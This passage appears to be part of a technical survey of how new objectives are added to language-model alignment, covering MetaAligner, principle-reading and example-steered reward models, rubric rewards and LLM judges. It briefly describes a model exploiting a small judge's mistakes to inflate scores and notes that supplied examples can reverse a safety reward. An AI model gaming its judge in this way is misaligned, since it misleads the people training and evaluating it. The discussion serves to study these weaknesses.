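In use, the main model answers the question, then MetaAligner receives the question, the answer and the descriptions and writes a new version. It needs only text, so Yang and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose parameters aren't public. However, every answer requires a second round of generation.

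The training data limits what the descriptions can express. Shuffling the list of objectives teaches the model that their order carries no information, so a user can't show which objective matters most by putting it first. In every training example, the target is either better than the original answer on all the listed objectives or equal to it on all of them, so no example shows how to trade one objective against another. Leaving an objective off the list also isn't neutral, because in the last stage of training the target is equal to or worse than the original answer on the unlisted objectives.

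### Six unseen objectives

For the main test, the team used four trained objectives from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general questions: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. MetaAligner rewrote LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 questions, and the team added six new descriptions to the list one at a time. The last column below is a judgement from the wording of the descriptions:

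| Added objective | What the description asks for | Closest trained objective |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Facts and details, no vague arguments | Helpfulness |
| Factuality | Correct statements, nothing invented | Truthfulness and honesty |
| Readability | Easy to understand, not too technical | None |
| Fairness | Several points of view, no bias | Truthfulness, loosely |
| Repetition | No point made twice | None |
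| Length | Concise, nothing redundant | None |

GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, one objective at a time. Adding the description raised the 7-billion-parameter version's win rate by 25.2 points for specificity, 14.5 for factuality and 17.5 for readability. With all ten objectives on the list, this version won 48.5% of comparisons on the six new ones, and the 13-billion-parameter version won 61.25%. Ties don't count as wins, so 48.5% can still mean more wins than losses. The smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved only slightly on most of the new objectives.

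The trained objectives mostly kept their gains as the list grew, and their win rates stayed above those of the new ones. But adding one new objective sometimes worsened results on another. Adding fairness made the answers of the two larger versions less readable and less factual, presumably because covering several points of view takes more text and more claims. Yang and colleagues warn that they had the resources to test only six unseen objectives, which doesn't show clearly how the method would do on more.

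The six objectives may also be less varied than they seem, since factuality is nearly the same as truthfulness, and repetition and length largely overlap. All six are ordinary qualities of good prose that must have appeared many times in Llama 2's pretraining data. None is like compliance with a company's private policy or the security of a database query, which a model can't judge from the everyday meaning of a word. Length is probably the hardest of the six, because a shorter answer has less room for specifics, and only the largest version did well on it.

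Still, each objective's win rate jumped when its own description was added to the list. A general improvement in the writing wouldn't explain that timing, so the model seems to use the descriptions. It is less clear whether the special training was necessary. On the trained objectives, the team also asked LLaMA2-Chat-70B to revise its own answers, and the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner did better on six out of seven. They report no such comparison for the unseen objectives, where a capable model might do just as well if simply asked to be more concise.

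### Reward models that read principles

MetaAligner edits finished answers without changing the main model. Training the main model on a described objective requires a reward, which can come from a reward model that reads the description. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It receives a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the responses. The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and held out 50 for testing.

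On those 50, the model ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the Qwen3-8B model it started from and 63.0% to 71.4% for three reward models with fixed preferences. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5% without special training, so a strong general model seems to have much of the ability to apply a new principle already. But GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of four language models whose votes produced the reference rankings. Two people checked every ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted.

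The test principles are new, but the same people wrote them for the same five categories. Yu and colleagues went further in a case study, writing a principle outside the 200: a model should answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones gently, offering an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 safety prompts, using their reward model as the only source of reward. The trained model still refused most unsafe requests, offered constructive alternatives more often, and wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than before. Nobody retrained the reward model or chose a numerical weight, so the case study tests an unseen objective all the way from description to trained model. However, it covers only one principle and one model, and language models have seen a great deal of text about refusing harmful requests.

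The balance between the three goals came from the principle. When the team varied the wording, principles with clear priorities and structured rules gave better rewards. Someone therefore still has to decide what matters most, and words can be less exact than numbers. For example, a principle that puts accuracy before brevity could mean that brevity matters only between equally accurate answers, or it could leave the judge to decide how many extra words a small gain in accuracy is worth. The team's own training reward is a fixed weighted sum, with weights of 0.85 for ranking accuracy and 0.15 for format.

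*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that a judge's accuracy barely improved when it used principles it had written itself, but improved significantly when those principles were filtered first.

### Reward models steered by examples

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces ICRM, a reward model that takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers as input before it scores a new response. Its parameters stay fixed, and the examples alone determine which criterion it applies.

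For each response, ICRM outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. When it compares responses A and B, it combines them into

$$\mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}},\qquad \tau=1+\log(1+e^{s_A})+\log(1+e^{s_B})$$

The first number is the estimated probability that A is better by the standard of the examples. The second sets how narrow the range of plausible values around that estimate is. In training, ICRM learns to give the preferred response a high probability, with a penalty for moving away from complete uncertainty. The penalty has strength $\lambda/N$ for $N$ examples, so it weakens as examples accumulate. Hong and colleagues show that the best probability for a known preference is then

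$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

With their usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, this is 0.92 for one example and 0.994 for 16. A single example can't make the model almost certain. This is sensible because one pair usually fits many criteria.

When the answer labeled as better in the examples was consistently the more harmful or dishonest one, ICRM's judgments matched this reversed standard in up to 89% of new pairs. This is good evidence that the examples steer the reward, but it also means that anyone who supplies them can reverse a safety reward.

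To study trade-offs, the team mixed examples that favour answering harmless questions with examples that favour refusing dangerous ones, and varied the share of the first kind from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A larger share made ICRM more accurate on prompts that deserve an answer and less accurate on prompts that call for a refusal, and the results formed a fairly smooth curve. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the hypervolume of this curve (maximum 1) rose from 0.94 with four examples to 0.99 with 32.

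The value can be this close to 1 because the conflict is mild: the two groups contain different prompts, so a judge that recognises a dangerous question can be right about both. In a second test, which set helpfulness against safety on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the hypervolume reached only 0.40. Both curves measure how accurately ICRM ranks answers, and Hong and colleagues did not train a language model at different points along them. Their one training experiment used a single objective, correct maths. With ICRM as the reward and eight examples, the model scored 53.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.4% when the reward came from checking the final answer, but a different $\lambda$ gave 50.2%.

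Adding an objective to ICRM takes some pairs of answers and no retraining. The developer then has to choose what share of the examples should illustrate the objective, and that share acts as a weight. ICRM can follow this weight fairly closely. In one test, the team reversed the preference in a given fraction of 64 examples about moral dilemmas. The fraction of new pairs on which ICRM followed the reversed preference differed from the fraction reversed by about 8 percentage points on average.

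Steering a reward model well can take many examples. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the level of an ordinary fixed reward model. Yu and colleagues' model reached 86.4% on the same benchmark with a written principle that puts accuracy ahead of style and length. Their model is twice the size of the example-steered one and reasons before it scores, so the gap doesn't show that written principles generally work better than examples.

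### Rubrics and their points

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, much like a marking scheme for an exam question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual way to train on one. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion $k$, with $c_k$ equal to 1 or 0, and the reward is the share of available points that the response earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

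A developer can add an objective to a rubric by adding a line, and each prompt can have its own rubric. But each new line needs a point value, so the weights are again set by hand. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, reproduce a rubric about cardiac arrest from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health prompts with criteria from experts. It gives 10 points for the correct depth of chest compressions, 7 for the correct ventilation rate, and 6 for a warning against routine use of calcium. A developer who wants to add a criterion about tone has to decide how many points it is worth, and may have to decide again for the next prompt.

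The weighted sum also has its usual problem here, because a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the reward on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the cardiac arrest rubric, two 6-point items together outweigh the item on compression depth. One remedy in that paper is to group criteria so that a response earns nothing for any of them unless it meets them all. This is a hand-written condition, like those for brevity and correctness. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead links the criteria in a graph, so that the credit for one can depend on another. For example, an explanation of a diagnosis is worth little if the diagnosis is wrong.

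Criteria with equal points still have unequal influence when the judge returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures each criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, which is the difference between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3, so a criterion one standard deviation above the mean counts about 2.5 times as much as one with the same points that is one standard deviation below. A vaguely worded new criterion could have much less influence than its points suggest because the judge is less decisive about it.

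Surprisingly, the rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues removed the imbalance by using the correct labels to give all criteria the same gain. The share of response groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain enlarges the noise in that criterion's scores, as happens when GDPO normalises a nearly saturated reward. Their own method leaves the gains unchanged and limits how far any single criterion can separate two responses.

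*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests a method that avoids combining separate scores arithmetically. The judge reads the whole rubric, including how important each criterion is, and returns one overall score. The developer doesn't have to tune numbers, but because the judge makes the trade-off between criteria internally, nobody can see how much weight a new criterion gets or check that the weight stays the same across responses.

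### One group of criteria at a time

Lan and colleagues drop the single weighted score during training. They sort all criteria into five classes (accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and train on one class per epoch, which is one pass through the training prompts. The default order starts with completeness and accuracy and ends with communication quality. They trained on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, tested on the other 1,000, and averaged over five random seeds:

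| Qwen3 model | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The new method scored higher at every size. Each step took about half as long because the judge had fewer criteria to read. Llama and Mistral models improved by similar amounts.

The order of the classes matters too. To find a good order, the team trained a copy of the model on each class with a fraction of the data, then trained the model on the class whose copy scored best, using all the data. They repeated this for 15 epochs. On the 4B model, the score rose from 0.712 with random fixed orders to 0.746 when the trial runs used 30% of the data. But five trial runs at 30% each make the total computation 2.5 times as large, which cancels the saving from the faster steps. The paper describes only a training set and an evaluation set,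 so the search may have chosen classes using the same prompts that produced the final score.

Weights remain in several places. Each class reward is a weighted sum of points, and the search needs one overall score to choose between the copies. The time spent on each class acts as another weight. In every search, each of the five classes appeared exactly three times, so they got equal shares of the training and only their order changed.

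Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to higher reward variance. Averaging the classes smooths out differences between responses, so the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's normalisation cancels differences in variance. A more likely reason is that each class is normalised separately when it is the only reward, so classes with many points can't outweigh the others. GDPO would also normalise each class separately, but within a single update. The team argues that such methods don't suit rubrics, whose criteria differ from prompt to prompt. But once the criteria are grouped into five fixed classes, GDPO could be compared with training on one class at a time, which would show whether alternating between classes adds anything.

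A new criterion that fits one of the five classes needs no change to the method. A new class would need its own epochs and a place in the order, and Lan and colleagues did not test that case. Ramesh and colleagues saw forgetting when they trained on one task after another, so adding safety as a final stage would be risky unless training later returned to the old classes.

### When a language model is the judge

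All of these methods depend on how well a language model interprets the new objective. The model acting as judge may have been trained on much the same text as the model it scores, so it may accept the same false claim or miss the same security flaw. Training can't correct such a shared error, because the judge scores the wrong answer as correct. When there are several criteria, fluent writing may also raise the judge's scores on all of them at once.

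Lan and colleagues provide a useful measurement. They trained Qwen3-4B with judges of different sizes and scored the results both with the training judge and with the 32-billion-parameter one. These are the figures for the weighted sum:

| Judge used in training | Score from that judge | Score from the 32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.65 |
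| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the model and its judge were the same size and from the same family, the judge's score was 0.22 higher than the larger judge's. Some of this gap may be leniency that existed before training, which would do little harm under GRPO. The rest would come from answers that exploit the small judge's mistakes. Alternating between classes made little difference, with the 4B judge giving 0.84 and the 32B judge 0.66. The last row can't be checked this way because the same judge, which is from the model's family, supplied both the rewards and the test score.

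The test of MetaAligner has a related weakness, because GPT-4 both provided the UltraFeedback preferences used to train MetaAligner and judged its answers on the six unseen objectives. If GPT-4 tends to favour a certain style, MetaAligner could have learned that style and won comparisons on fairness or factuality because of it. Style is unlikely to be the only cause, since the win rate on each objective jumped when that objective's description was added to the list, but human judges might have reported smaller gains for the same answers.

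Such errors are harder to notice with an unseen objective, because it usually has no labelled data yet. A developer can have people score a small sample of answers on the new criterion and compare their scores with the judge's. The sample should include answers from late in training, when the model has had the most time to adapt to the judge's mistakes.
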